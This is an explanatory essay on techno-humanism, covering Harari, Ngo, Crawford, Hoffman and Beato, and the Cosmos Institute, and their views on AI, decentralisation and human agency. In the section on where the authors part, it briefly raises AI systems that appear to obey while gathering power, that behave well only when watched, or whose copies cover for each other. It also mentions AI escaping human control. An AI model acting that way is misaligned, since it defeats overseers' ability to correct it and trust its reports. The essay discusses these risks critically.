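# Techno-humanist visions of AI: epistemic humility, distributed coordination and human agency

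## What is techno-humanism?

Techno-humanism is the view that technological progress is good because it serves human ends, and that people should steer it so that they keep the power to judge and choose for themselves. Techno-humanists want to build artificial intelligence (AI) and to stay in charge of where it leads. Most also think that nobody can foresee or design the course of such a general technology, so decisions about it should rest with many independent people and organisations. They are a loose group of thinkers with no party or founding text. Some have never used the word "techno-humanism", and those who do use it in different senses. They disagree even about whether AI development should go faster or slower.

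### Where the word comes from

The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised the word "techno-humanism" in *Homo Deus* (2015 in Hebrew, 2016 in English), a book about what humanity might attempt once famine, plague and war recede. Harari treats ideologies as a kind of religion. *Salvation by algorithm* (Harari, 2016) uses "religion" for anything that justifies human norms by appeal to a superhuman order. That includes communism, and would include the "techno-religions" he expected to emerge from Silicon Valley and promise salvation through algorithms and genes.

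Harari describes techno-humanism and a rival, "dataism". He told WIRED (2017) that techno-humanism would amplify human power by creating cyborgs and connecting people to computers, but "still sees human interests and desires as the highest authority in the universe". The American Scholar's *More Than Human* quotes the dataist creed from his book, which holds that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing is worth what it contributes to data processing. A dataist can grant that humans used to be special, since for a long time they were the best data processors. In the part of the interview that appears in Apologia Report's *Could "big data" fuel a new religion?* (2017), Harari says the turning point comes when an outside algorithm understands a person's feelings and choices better than she does. From then on, he thinks, technology stops amplifying humans and starts to make them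 redundant.

Bentz (2025), in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, describes techno-humanism as the "more conservative" of the two. It keeps authority with humans but would radically change the body. The Irish Times' *Homo Deus by Yuval Noah Harari* quotes the line that techno-humanists agree Homo sapiens "has run its course". They propose upgrading humans through genetic engineering, nanotechnology and brain-computer links so that human minds stay relevant beside the algorithms.

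Harari did not recommend techno-humanism. He thought it unstable because it makes the human will the supreme authority and then builds tools that can rewrite the will. In a podcast he recorded with the venture capital firm a16z, one of the hosts imagined a headset that stimulates the brain until the wearer wants to practise the piano. A wish that the device can produce is a poor authority on how to use it. Bentz, a hostile reader, takes Harari for a prophet of human enhancement. That reading is hard to reconcile with the end of Harari's book, where he calls his scenarios "possibilities rather than prophecies".

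The meaning of techno-humanism shifted in October 2023. On the 16th, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) made a case for technology and markets with few reservations in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Later that month, the AI researcher Richard Ngo responded by arguing for techno-humanism. Ngo credited Harari with the term and broadly accepted his description, but thought re-engineering brains was a long way off. He first wants people to understand themselves and machines well enough to steer technology, rather than alter themselves to keep up with it, as Harari's techno-humanists would. This calls for a science of what people value, and of how minds and institutions work, that is good enough to show which technologies will help.

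Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes the study and defence of progress, seems to have come up with the word independently. In *On "techno-humanism"*, Crawford (2024) says he wanted a name that would convey both the value of technology and human well-being as its goal, chose this one, and then looked for others who had used it. *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he began to publish in instalments in 2024, defines techno-humanism as the belief that scientific and industrial advances are valuable only because they make human lives better in the long run. This defence of technology therefore depends on its results and would not cover a technology that left people worse off.

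Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the writer Greg Beato added a "techno-humanist compass" in their book *Superagency* (2025). Hoffman, in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt, prefers a compass to a blueprint because a compass gives a direction and leaves the route open. Theirs points towards technologies that widen human agency, "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". Hoffman concludes that billions of people should get their hands on AI early and that society should correct its course as it learns. He thinks pauses and prohibitions will fail, since rival companies and countries will not hold to them. (He sits on Microsoft's board and was an early funder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He discloses these interests and argues that they make him better informed.)

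Techno-humanists disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Ngo likens slower development to braking before a sharp bend, while Hoffman wants people's urgency to match the speed of change. Crawford regards progress as fragile and in need of constant protection, whereas Ngo trusts the long upward trend to survive most setbacks. Much of the disagreement about speed follows from this difference, because someone who thinks progress could easily stall will be reluctant to slow it down.

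### Who belongs to the family

Three commitments identify techno-humanist views better than use of the term does. The first is epistemic humility, the view that nobody, including experts and regulators, knows where AI will lead, and that policy should allow for that. The second is decentralisation, a preference for many centres of decision-making over one. The third is preserving human agency, so that people still form their own aims and can act on them when machines are far more capable than today's.

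Harari's original techno-humanism fails this test. It treats human desire as the highest authority, but it is compatible with the outcome he warned of, in which a small elite of upgraded superhumans presides over a mass of people with no economic use. The Cosmos Institute, an American nonprofit, passes the test, though it does not use the label. Its founder, Brendan McCord, places it between "existential pessimism", whose adherents want to pause AI, and an accelerationism in which some proponents treat humans as a stepping stone to a post-human future. The institute's three pillars are reason, decentralisation and human autonomy, which it associates with John Stuart Mill, Alexis de Tocqueville and Aristotle. By reason it means broad access to diverse opinions as the route to truth. This is close to epistemic humility, because Mill defended such access on the ground that people are fallible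 and that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he cannot be wrong.

Three other writers share these commitments but do not call themselves techno-humanists. The philosopher Philipp Koralus leads the Human-Centered AI Lab that the Cosmos Institute announced at Oxford. Séb Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and writes about software that could bargain on people's behalf. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his view techno-optimism, or "d/acc" for short, in an essay that habryka (2023) excerpted as *My techno-optimism*.

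Neither Crawford nor Hoffman fully covers all three themes. Crawford's definition includes human well-being and agency but not humility or the dispersal of power. Hoffman says a lot about humility and agency, but his call for broad access to AI tools leaves open who should own the companies that make them.

### The vocabulary

Several ordinary words have narrower meanings in this debate. *Agency* is the capacity to form aims and bring about effects in the world. A tenant who wants the heating repaired, knows whom to call and gets a plumber to come is exercising agency. *Autonomy* is self-direction, which means judging and choosing by one's own reasoning, not merely getting what one wants. On the a16z podcast, Harari described how a person can gradually lose autonomy, and compared the resulting life to "being a baby forever". An algorithm picks books so well that a reader lets it choose all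 her books, and later, perhaps, her studies, her job and her husband. Nobody has forced or cheated her, and every choice may suit her better than her own would have.

*Epistemic humility* means recognising that one's knowledge of facts, consequences and values is limited and may be wrong, and acting accordingly. For example, a cook who doubts a recipe's salt measurement can add a little, taste, and then add more if needed. Doubting the measurement but adding it all at once would not count. Past forecasts give both optimists and pessimists about technology reason for modesty. Hoffman recalls that labour experts in 1961 expected automation to increase the number of permanently unemployed people, and that optimists were promised flying cars that never arrived.

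*Decentralisation* spreads decisions and power over many independent people or bodies that can act on local knowledge and correct one another. In a town with ten bakeries, for example, each baker decides every night how many loaves to bake. A baker who makes too many wastes flour, while the others sell out and learn from his mistake. If a single office set the number for every bakery, one guess that was too low would leave the whole town short of bread. The AI equivalent of that office is *centralised capability*, where one state, one international body or a very few firms build or control the most powerful systems.

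Dispersed people still have to reach agreements. *Transaction costs* are the time, effort and money it takes to find the other parties to a deal, negotiate it and enforce it. For example, thirty households might each gladly pay a little to have a noisy builder start an hour later, but they never make the offer because nobody will go door to door to organize it.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, often on behalf of a person, its *principal*. A chatbot can list the trains to Lyon, while an agent told to get its principal there by Friday for under a hundred euros also compares the options, buys a ticket and adds the trip to her calendar. *Alignment* is the problem of getting such a system to act on the intentions or values of the people it serves. If the agent books a journey that leaves at four in the morning and has three changes, it has followed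 her instructions but not her intentions. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do, including the entire jobs of travel agents, accountants and solicitors.

*Gradual disempowerment* is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. Suppose every employer in a town replaces its staff with software, each for sensible reasons. After some years, the council gets very little of its revenue from wages and most of it from the owners of machines, so councillors have less reason to listen to residents. Nobody planned this change, and it happened too gradually for anyone to object on a particular day.

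*Accelerationism* is the view that technological development, including AI, should go as fast as possible with few restraints. Its best-known recent form is "effective accelerationism", or *e/acc*. Buterin's rival proposal, *d/acc*, is to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies ahead of others.

### Three neighbouring positions

Transhumanists, in Bentz's summary, want to radically enhance human intellect, mood, morals and lifespan, and hope eventually to achieve immortality. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, traces the movement back to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology points out a tension, since transhumanists claim humanism as their heritage but also project a future in which machine intelligence takes over and leaves the human condition behind. Harari's techno-humanism is close to transhumanism,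 but techno-humanism in the later sense of the term doesn't require people to alter their bodies or brains. It aims to improve the tools and institutions around them. Ngo also argues that transhumanists think so much about the individual that they neglect relationships and communities.

Digital humanism is based on the Vienna Manifesto of 2019. Its signatories, many of them computer scientists, called for technology that respects human rights and democracy, for effective regulation, and for intervention against technology monopolies. Digital humanists share the techno-humanists' worry about concentrated power, but they look first to law and public institutions to address it, while techno-humanists tend to look to experiment, competition and further invention.

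Human-centred AI is chiefly a school of design. Its practitioners ask whether a particular system, such as a diagnostic aid, leaves its user informed and in control. Techno-humanists ask this too, but they also ask what happens to a society where every system meets that standard and people have still handed over most of their decisions. The names overlap in practice, since Koralus's laboratory and a Stanford institute that Hoffman donates to both have "human-centered" in their titles.

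### Where AI stood in October 2026

As long as AI systems did little without a person at every step, the question of who steers them had little practical importance. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the figure at three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. An agent that does two working days' worth of work before anyone looks at the result has made many choices that its principal never saw.

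The laboratories also report that AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic stated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the priorities. This is also the company's own measurement, and Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours.

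## What do the main techno-humanist authors propose?

These authors agree that people should stay in charge of AI, but they differ on who should make that happen. Richard Ngo would start with scientists, Brendan McCord with programmers who have studied philosophy, and Jason Crawford with engineers who treat each danger as the next problem to solve. Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato would start with the public, by giving everyone access to AI early and learning from what happens.

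### Ngo: a science of minds and institutions

Ngo argues that knowledge has grown unevenly. "We understand machines but not minds", he wrote in 2023, and he thinks the same ignorance extends to institutions, communities and values. He blames this ignorance for bad political decisions, misaligned AI and fragile societies. He would use science and AI to fill the gap. Critics of technology often make a similar argument but defer to the humanities, whereas Ngo expects little from academic humanities departments.

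Some of the research would be on artificial minds. If researchers knew how a model's motives form, they could build models that deserve more trust, and they might also learn something about human minds. Ngo also wants the internet to be full of experiments in how people can interact. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price gives a running estimate of each event's probability. In a delegative democracy, a voter can lend her vote on hospitals to a nurse she trusts, and later take it back. In an adversarial collaboration, two researchers who disagree design a single test together. Existing institutions could then copy whatever worked. Ngo also wants people to design protocols for checking the knowledge that AI generates, since many fields have already published findings that failed when other scientists repeated the studies.

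His goal is to give society better "steering wheels" and "brakes" in place of the "blunt cudgels" it often has now. Two of his cases show why a rule that slows all of biology equally would work badly. The RTS,S malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials, and he attributes six of them to precautions by the World Health Organization after other regulators had approved it. Meanwhile, scientists were learning to make viruses more dangerous, which he considers the most prominent way the world has become more vulnerable.

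Ngo gives two reasons to think such a science is possible. First, a few core insights revealed deep structure in the very complex subjects of economics and evolutionary biology, and AI should soon help people find more such insights. Second, Wikipedia succeeded beyond anyone's expectations, so there may be other institutions as valuable that no one has built yet.

The weak point is the step from knowing to doing. Mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that when the candidate with the most votes wins, the winner can be someone who would lose to every rival in a two-way race. Many countries still vote this way, partly because the people who could change the rule won office under it. More voting theory would not remove that obstacle. Ngo partly concedes the point, since he says that techno-humanists have yet to flesh out these ideas, push for their adoption or offer a vision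 that people would fight for. (Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay, and left in 2024.)

### McCord and the Cosmos Institute: philosophy into code

McCord's Cosmos Institute worries less about what scientists don't know than about the habits AI users may lose. In its founding announcement, it warned that AI could become an "autocomplete for life", supplying easy answers until people no longer look for the truth themselves. It has similar fears about its other two pillars, which draw on Tocqueville and Aristotle. Tocqueville, who toured the United States in the 1830s, thought its democracy depended on the associations citizens formed without instructions from above. AI could make such groups easier to form, or it could isolate each person in a reality of their own choosing. The institute takes from Aristotle the view that a free person needs self-mastery and practice in deliberation,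 as well as an absence of interference. People in a free country can therefore lose their autonomy if they let machines decide for them out of convenience.

The institute's remedy is a "philosophy-to-code pipeline". McCord wants programmers to turn philosophical principles into software, as America's founders turned them into law, arguing that AI systems will shape so much of life. The institute funds Philipp Koralus's laboratory at Oxford, the HAI Lab, according to *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (Daily Nous, 2024). The lab cites Bertrand Russell as its classic precedent, because his work on the nature of mathematical knowledge eventually led to Alan Turing's definition of a universal computer. But that took more than two decades and nobody planned it, so it is weak evidence that a funder can produce such a result deliberately.

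One of the laboratory's own projects is a better example of turning a philosophical theory into code. Koralus holds that human reasoning is organised around questions, and that people seek judgments that stay stable as they raise further questions. The laboratory has released PyETR, an open-source program that models this theory. In a related project, its researchers used the program to test whether language models make the same predictable reasoning mistakes as people.

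Most of the institute's other support is small and quick. Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* offers builders up to $10,000 and 90 days to make a working prototype. It also has a $1 million pool of cash and computing credits, shared with the American free-speech organisation FIRE, for work on truth-seeking. The fellowships are larger, usually $75,000 a year. Cosmos Institute's *Research & Fellowships* says the 2025 fellows produced open-source software and papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

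The grants have paid for some inventive tools. A prototype called Priori shows users the many hidden decisions in a chatbot's answer, such as what to emphasise and whose values to assume, and lets them adjust those decisions with controls beside the answer. Other grantees have written papers for leading conferences, and one turned his prototype into a company. Projects from the largest cohort so far, listed in Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees*, include a shared archive that sends a user's questions to her friends instead of answering them, and a voice examiner that makes people defend their ideas. Another grantee is measuring whether AI reduces the production of knowledge on Wikipedia, a question that also matters to Ngo's argument.

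The institute has not yet shown that these outputs make anyone more autonomous. Priori's maker is only now studying its effect on users, and ninety days is a short time to find out whether a tool changes someone's habits of thought. Of the 80 projects, 40 are in a track for human autonomy, 33 are in one for truth-seeking and seven came out of a seminar at Oxford. Decentralisation has no track of its own, although a few projects serve it, such as an attempt to compress AI models until they run on personal hardware. The institute has therefore produced least on the question of who controls the most powerful systems.

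In Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, McCord recalls that he began reading philosophy at night just after two AI startups he founded had sold for $400 million. A sister organisation, Cosmos Holdings, invests in startups, according to *Introducing Cosmos*, a post by a founding member. Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* lists research fellows who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a founding fellow and gave the laboratory's annual lecture, *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not*, in May 2026. These connections may help the institute's ideas reach the people who build AI, but they also link it to companies whose power a decentraliser would want to examine.

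### Crawford: dangers as problems to solve

Crawford describes the history of progress as the growth of human agency. The Roots of Progress' *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto, wrapup and publishing announcement* treats the first farmers' poor diet and the new hazards created by later industries as only apparent counterexamples. Crawford extends this idea to nature, which he says has no value apart from its value to people, and to the climate, where he would replace the goal of stopping climate change with controlling the climate.

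In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford calls the right attitude to the dangers of progress "solutionism". A solutionist looks into a problem at the first hint of it, measures it, and then prevents or repairs the damage. He distinguishes this from "techno-solutionism", the belief that every problem has a technological answer. For example, roads became safer through seat belts, but also through driving tests and campaigns against drunk driving. He also denies that safety competes with progress. People want drugs that make them healthier, so a trial that delays a drug to show that it is safe contributes to progress.

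His best examples show what motivates people to do this work. When electricity first came into buildings, fires increased, and by the early 1890s investigators had traced them to faulty wiring and appliances. Fire insurers sponsored Underwriters' Laboratories, whose engineers bought products on the open market, inspected factories and tried to make the products fail. One cheap toaster was in flames within six minutes. Los Angeles smog took longer to address. The engineer Eugene Houdry demonstrated a small device that cleaned exhaust gases with a catalyst in 1954, but catalytic converters became standard on new American cars only in 1975. Some of that delay was technical, but car makers began their intensive research after clean-air laws required drastic cuts in emissions.

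Insurers funded the testing of toasters because they had to pay for the fires. Car makers didn't have to pay for the smog, so it took a law to make them act. Crawford compares the outside organisations that test new AI models to Underwriters' Laboratories, and he expects developers to keep becoming more careful. But anyone who tests an AI model before its release depends on the developer for access, whereas a laboratory can buy a toaster in a shop without the manufacturer's permission. AI developers will also have less reason to be careful if other people pay for most of the damage.

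The chapter on AI, *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, is much more hopeful. Crawford compares AI to the engines that took over physical work. The average American uses about as much energy as a hundred labourers could supply working day and night. Crawford imagines each person also having a hundred artificial assistants, and estimates from the growth in computer chips that the United States could have the computing power for this by about 2037. He expects AI to take decades to change most of the economy, because people must fit it to each new use.

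People would keep their agency in that economy by moving into management. A programmer would lead a team of AI programmers, and many more people could run companies. Once AI was good enough to run the companies too, humanity would become "the board of directors for the economy and the world". Crawford adds that this board would have to question the advice it gets, check facts for itself, demand regular audits and replace models that perform badly. To address the worry that AI will work too fast for anyone to supervise, he proposes using some AIs to check others. That requires several different models, since an AI might not report a copy of itself.

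But company directors have power because they act for the owners. Crawford notes that if machines replace workers entirely, economists can write output as *A* × *K*, where *A* is productivity and *K* is capital. The formula no longer includes labour, and people would lose the influence they get from being needed at work. He assumes that "we will still be owners". Someone who lives on her wages and has no savings would not be an owner, and the chapter's advice on managing AI would not change that.

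*As we may vibe* (Crawford, 2026) describes how Crawford was able to try out the management role after a year of improvements in AI software. He used AI coding agents to build a to-do list, a monitor for his websites and an arithmetic game for his daughter. With three or four agents at work, reviewing their output and choosing their next tasks took up all his attention. The agents also needed an experienced manager. One recommended against writing a plan first, so he skipped it, and he discovered only after bugs appeared that the agent had not been writing automated tests, a very basic precaution. He doubts that someone without his nearly twenty years in the industry could have built an app of any complexity this way.

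This is hard to reconcile with the chapter, where he predicted that running a company would take less skill. He answers that the gap will soon close, because in March 2026 he thought that teams of agents able to work like a complete software firm, with some agents reviewing the work of others, were only about a year away. A customer could then get a good app without being able to judge its quality. She would be less like a manager, as Crawford was, and more like a client who trusts her supplier.

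Crawford finished the online series in October 2025, and MIT Press plans to publish a revised version as a book. A bookseller lists it for spring 2027 under a new title, *The Progress Manifesto* (Crawford, 2027). "Techno-humanism" is no longer in the title but remains in the description, with almost the same definition. Crawford runs a nonprofit and spent 18 years as a software engineer, engineering manager and startup founder, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jason Crawford*.

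### Hoffman and Beato: release early, then correct

Hoffman and Beato use "superagency" to mean what happens when so many people gain new abilities from AI that the benefits spread through society, even to those who don't use it. Cars had a similar effect, since a patient who has never driven is better off if her doctor can drive to her house.

Hoffman and Beato sort opinion about AI into four groups. Doomers fear that a superintelligent AI could escape control and destroy humanity. Gloomers worry more about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, bias and disinformation, and want strong official oversight. Zoomers expect the benefits to far outweigh the harms and want developers left alone. Hoffman and Beato call themselves bloomers, who are optimistic but think the public must take part in steering AI. The scheme mixes up what people expect with what they want to do about it. Ngo, for example,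 thinks the most likely outcome is wonderful, but he also takes loss of control seriously and would rather AI developed more slowly, so he would fit in at least two of the groups.

The bloomers' method is *iterative deployment*. A developer releases a system to the public early, watches how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and releases a better version. OpenAI made the approach famous when it opened ChatGPT to everyone in November 2022.

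There is a good case for releasing AI to the public gradually. Millions of users will find faults and uses that no laboratory could anticipate. If each version is only a little more capable than the last, mistakes should appear while they are still small, and schools, courts and employers have time to adjust. People who have used a technology can also argue about it from experience. The alternative is for a few companies or officials to decide in private what everyone else is ready for, which is hard to reconcile with either humility or decentralisation.

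The main objection to iterative deployment is that it tests AI on the public without their consent and exposes them to the harm. Crawford, citing the business professor Ethan Mollick, notes that students who use ChatGPT for homework without guidance learn less and do worse in exams, but that it can improve learning when they have a teacher's guidance and good prompts. Schools found this out through iterative deployment. Later students may benefit, but a corrected version doesn't make up for what the earlier students failed to learn that year.

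Some harmful products also cannot be recalled. Before 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without testing its safety. Crawford recounts how a toxic medicine killed more than a hundred people in 1937 before inspectors tracked down the remaining supplies. Correcting the mistake after release was possible only because the inspectors could seize the bottles. Once a developer has published the files that make up an AI model, anyone can copy them, and inspectors cannot collect the copies. "The one thing we don't have is a reset button", Ngo writes of the most extreme case, an AI that escapes human control.

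Hoffman and Beato would reply that fast development makes products safer because faults get fixed sooner. That is plausible for faults that users notice and report, such as an invented legal citation, but less so for the slow loss of autonomy that Harari described. A user who hands over more and more of her choices may be satisfied at every stage and never complain, and the developer may take her growing reliance as a sign that the product is improving. Iterative deployment therefore needs someone to look for harms that users don't report.

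OpenAI and Microsoft, the companies to which Hoffman has ties, stand to gain from early release.

### Where they part

| | Is AI a tool? | Is slowing down ever right? | What should the state do? | Do markets already serve human ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | For now; later an agent with its own values | Yes, as AI nears human level | Make better decisions without gathering more power | Largely so far, with grave exceptions |
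| McCord | It should be one | No general pause | Protect rights and reform gradually | They bring abundance, which is not yet flourishing |
| Crawford | It is more like staff whom people manage | Yes, for particular hazards | Enforce the law, while engineers prevent harm | Mostly, if people also work on safety |
| Hoffman and Beato | Yes, one that extends agency | Pauses will fail | Regulate in the light of experience | Mostly, through cheap and popular services |

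Much of the rest depends on whether AI is a tool. Ngo argues that longer tasks require more judgments about what matters. A software travel agent has to weigh its client's sleep against her money, and an AI running a company would have to weigh far more. At some point it makes sense to say that the system has values. Hundreds of millions of people may use copies of one model, so any bias in its values would skew decisions everywhere in the same direction. Ngo hopes that such AIs will be wise teachers, but he also thinks that they could appear to obey while gathering power, and that nobody yet understands how their motives develop well enough to rule this out.

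McCord argues that if AI is only a tool, people still have to work out what is good and guide it accordingly. He worries about accelerationists who see AI as something higher than humanity, because people would then have nothing left to decide. This is a reason to want AI to remain a tool, but it doesn't show that it will. Crawford's ideal AI employee works diligently, "doing whatever you ask", yet he also wants AI agents to report dangerous or unethical orders. These aims conflict, because an employee who reports her manager isn't doing whatever he asks. Crawford also worries that copies of one model might cover for each other. His safeguards make most sense if Ngo is right.

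Hoffman and Beato's proposal depends the most on the answer, because it relies on repeated correction, which works on a product whose faults show up in use. An agent that behaved well because it was being watched could pass every round, and its developer would become more confident each time.

McCord is the firmest opponent of slowing AI development. The Cosmos Institute calls a pause "not only impossible in an open society but also unwise", and asks readers to imagine the loss if people had paused before Darwin or Einstein. The comparison doesn't work well, because a pause on building more powerful AI models would leave people free to think and publish. Open societies may also be able to pause. Crawford praises the biologists who called for a voluntary halt to certain genetic experiments until they could agree on safety rules, as they did at Asilomar, California, in 1975. But that halt covered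 a few kinds of experiment in a small profession. Hoffman objects that rival companies and countries won't hold to a pause, and this objection is much stronger against a halt to AI, where there are many rivals and enormous sums of money involved. The objection is about whether a pause would last, though, so Ngo could accept it and still want one.

Ngo thinks that reckless progress puts humanity's whole future at risk, and that in theory this risk outweighs even the millions of lives lost to slower progress. But he notes that people have often used such calculations to justify tyranny and atrocity. He concludes that people should be extremely reluctant to let such calculations override liberties that have proved their worth, though he does not rule it out.

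All four distrust central direction, so they have trouble saying who should enforce the safeguards they want. McCord borrows two Greek words for order, *taxis* for order designed from above and *kosmos* for order that evolves from below. He favours *kosmos*, together with constitutional government and gradual reform, and warns against a world-state even as a protection from catastrophe. Crawford says "we" should audit AI systems regularly. Audits achieve little unless someone can demand the records and act on them, and for the largest AI companies that is probably a government. Crawford's closing message makes the people at the frontier of research responsible for preventing harm, but his account of smog supports a larger role for the state.

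Their disagreement about markets is partly about what counts as a human end. Hoffman and Beato point to the "private commons", their term for services such as online maps that companies own and that people use for little or no money. Users evidently value these services. McCord would ask whether people who have everything they want are still using their own judgment, which we can't tell from how popular the services are. Ngo credits markets with near-miraculous prosperity, but he objects that factory farms, which supply cheap meat to people who want it, kill about as many animals every year as there have ever been human beings. He regards this as exploitation on a vast scale. Crawford's definition of progress mentions only human well-being, so it is hard to see how he could count the animals' suffering in itself as a failure of progress.

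## What does epistemic humility imply for how AI should be developed?

Suppose a school buys an AI tutor. The company that built it doesn't know that half the class missed fractions last year because the teacher was ill. Nobody knows how children who grow up with such tutors will think at forty. The parents disagree about whether school should mainly prepare children for work, form their character or pass on a faith.

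Techno-humanists appeal to three kinds of ignorance when they argue that no single body should direct AI: a company can lack local facts, no one knows the long-run consequences, and parents can disagree about what is valuable. But the three support different conclusions, and none favours decentralisation in every case.

### Local facts

The argument about local facts comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that knowledge of the available resources, and of how much people want each product, is scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory fragments, so no planner has all of it. If one did, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of calculation. Every economy involves planning, so Hayek thought the real dispute was whether one authority or many competing people should do it. He preferred whichever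 system would use more of what people know.

Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge from knowledge of particular circumstances. He conceded that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose the right experts. But the panel wouldn't know which machine was idle that week, or which cargo ship was about to sail half empty. He considered such knowledge just as useful to society as knowledge of a better technique.

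People can't simply report all their local knowledge to a central planner, because circumstances change daily and statistics leave out much of what matters. A statistician counts two stocks of timber as one resource even if one is damp and three hundred miles from the customer. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make decisions.

That man still needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and he can learn enough from prices. If tin becomes scarce, a manufacturer who uses it doesn't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. He sees that the price has risen, so he uses less. Other firms switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and soon tens of thousands of people are saving tin although hardly any of them know why. Hayek didn't think these adjustments were perfect, and he expected them to work less well when prices were rigid.

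His argument applies well to the use of AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a medical example in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly "predicting" diagnoses that doctors had already made. Anyone who knew the order of events on a ward could have seen the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to learn for itself how to use AI.

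Hayek's argument applies less well to decisions about which models to build and release. Whether a model could help someone make a virus deadlier is largely a scientific question, which Hayek conceded experts might be best placed to answer. Prices also leave out harm to third parties, as the price of petrol left out the smog in Los Angeles. So Hayek gives a good reason for letting schools and hospitals choose and adapt their own AI tools, but not for letting every AI company decide for itself whether its next model is safe. His premise may also weaken if AI lets a central body gather what only local people used to know.

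### Long-run consequences

It takes longer to learn what a new technology will do to a society than the few weeks a shipper who fills an empty hold needs to find out whether he judged the market correctly. In the Cosmos Institute essay on pessimism and accelerationism, McCord argues that human reason is too limited for people to imagine all the possible futures or wholly shape technology's effects in the medium and long term. He therefore prefers grown order (*kosmos*) to designed order (*taxis*), which he associates with attempts to re-engineer society from a clean slate. Someone redesigning society this way has to be right about the consequences in advance, whereas people in a grown order can change one part, see what happens and keep what works. The price system is an example of *kosmos*, since Hayek thought people had stumbled upon it without understanding it.

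But the two kinds of order depend on each other. McCord wants constitutional government, and people write constitutions deliberately so that other things can grow safely. A grown order can also be bad for the people in it, because what spreads doesn't always help them. For example, an AI tutor that children can't stop using may outsell one that teaches them fractions and leaves them time to play outside.

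The mathematician John von Neumann also thought people would have to work out how to handle technological progress as they went. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay in which von Neumann rejected any general cure for the dangers of progress and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He wasn't sure people could make them fast enough, because progress was speeding up and its effects had begun to reach the whole earth. AI may leave little time for this kind of gradual correction.

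Narayanan and Kapoor base a policy on this kind of modesty. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Productivity hardly improved for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong, and ask what a government should do when experts disagree about whether AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence.

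They don't think a compromise would work. Nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have powerful AI, might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. They also don't think governments can settle the matter by estimating probabilities. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

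Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Governments could protect the free press, hire more technical experts, build early-warning systems and shield whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor call such measures "no regret" policies because they would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also recommend competition, openly released models and a variety of regulators, but more cautiously and without calling them "no regret". These measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course. This matters for techno-humanists because the measures that decentralise power most are the ones that could backfire.

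The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. It concedes that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers, because a hospital may take years to reorganise around a new tool that a criminal can use the same day. It accepts that schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk from AI-assisted hacking, and that restricting access to the best models could help for a while. But it estimates that openly available models are only months behind, so it argues that governments should use those months to improve defences.

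They also explain why governments have done so little. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, while a president can restrict AI companies with a single order. So although resilience is the more modest policy, it demands more competence from government than restriction does.

### What is valuable

Researchers might eventually find out whether AI tutors make children more obedient, but their findings wouldn't tell parents how obedient children ought to be. McCord opposes reducing morality to a single unit, such as dollars or "utils", the units of well-being that some philosophers add up across people. He argues that most people don't treat family love, courage in war and religious devotion as interchangeable. He also thinks that people who add up well-being rely on an undefended intuition that the amount of suffering matters, even though they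 deny that it matters whether the suffering is near or far away.

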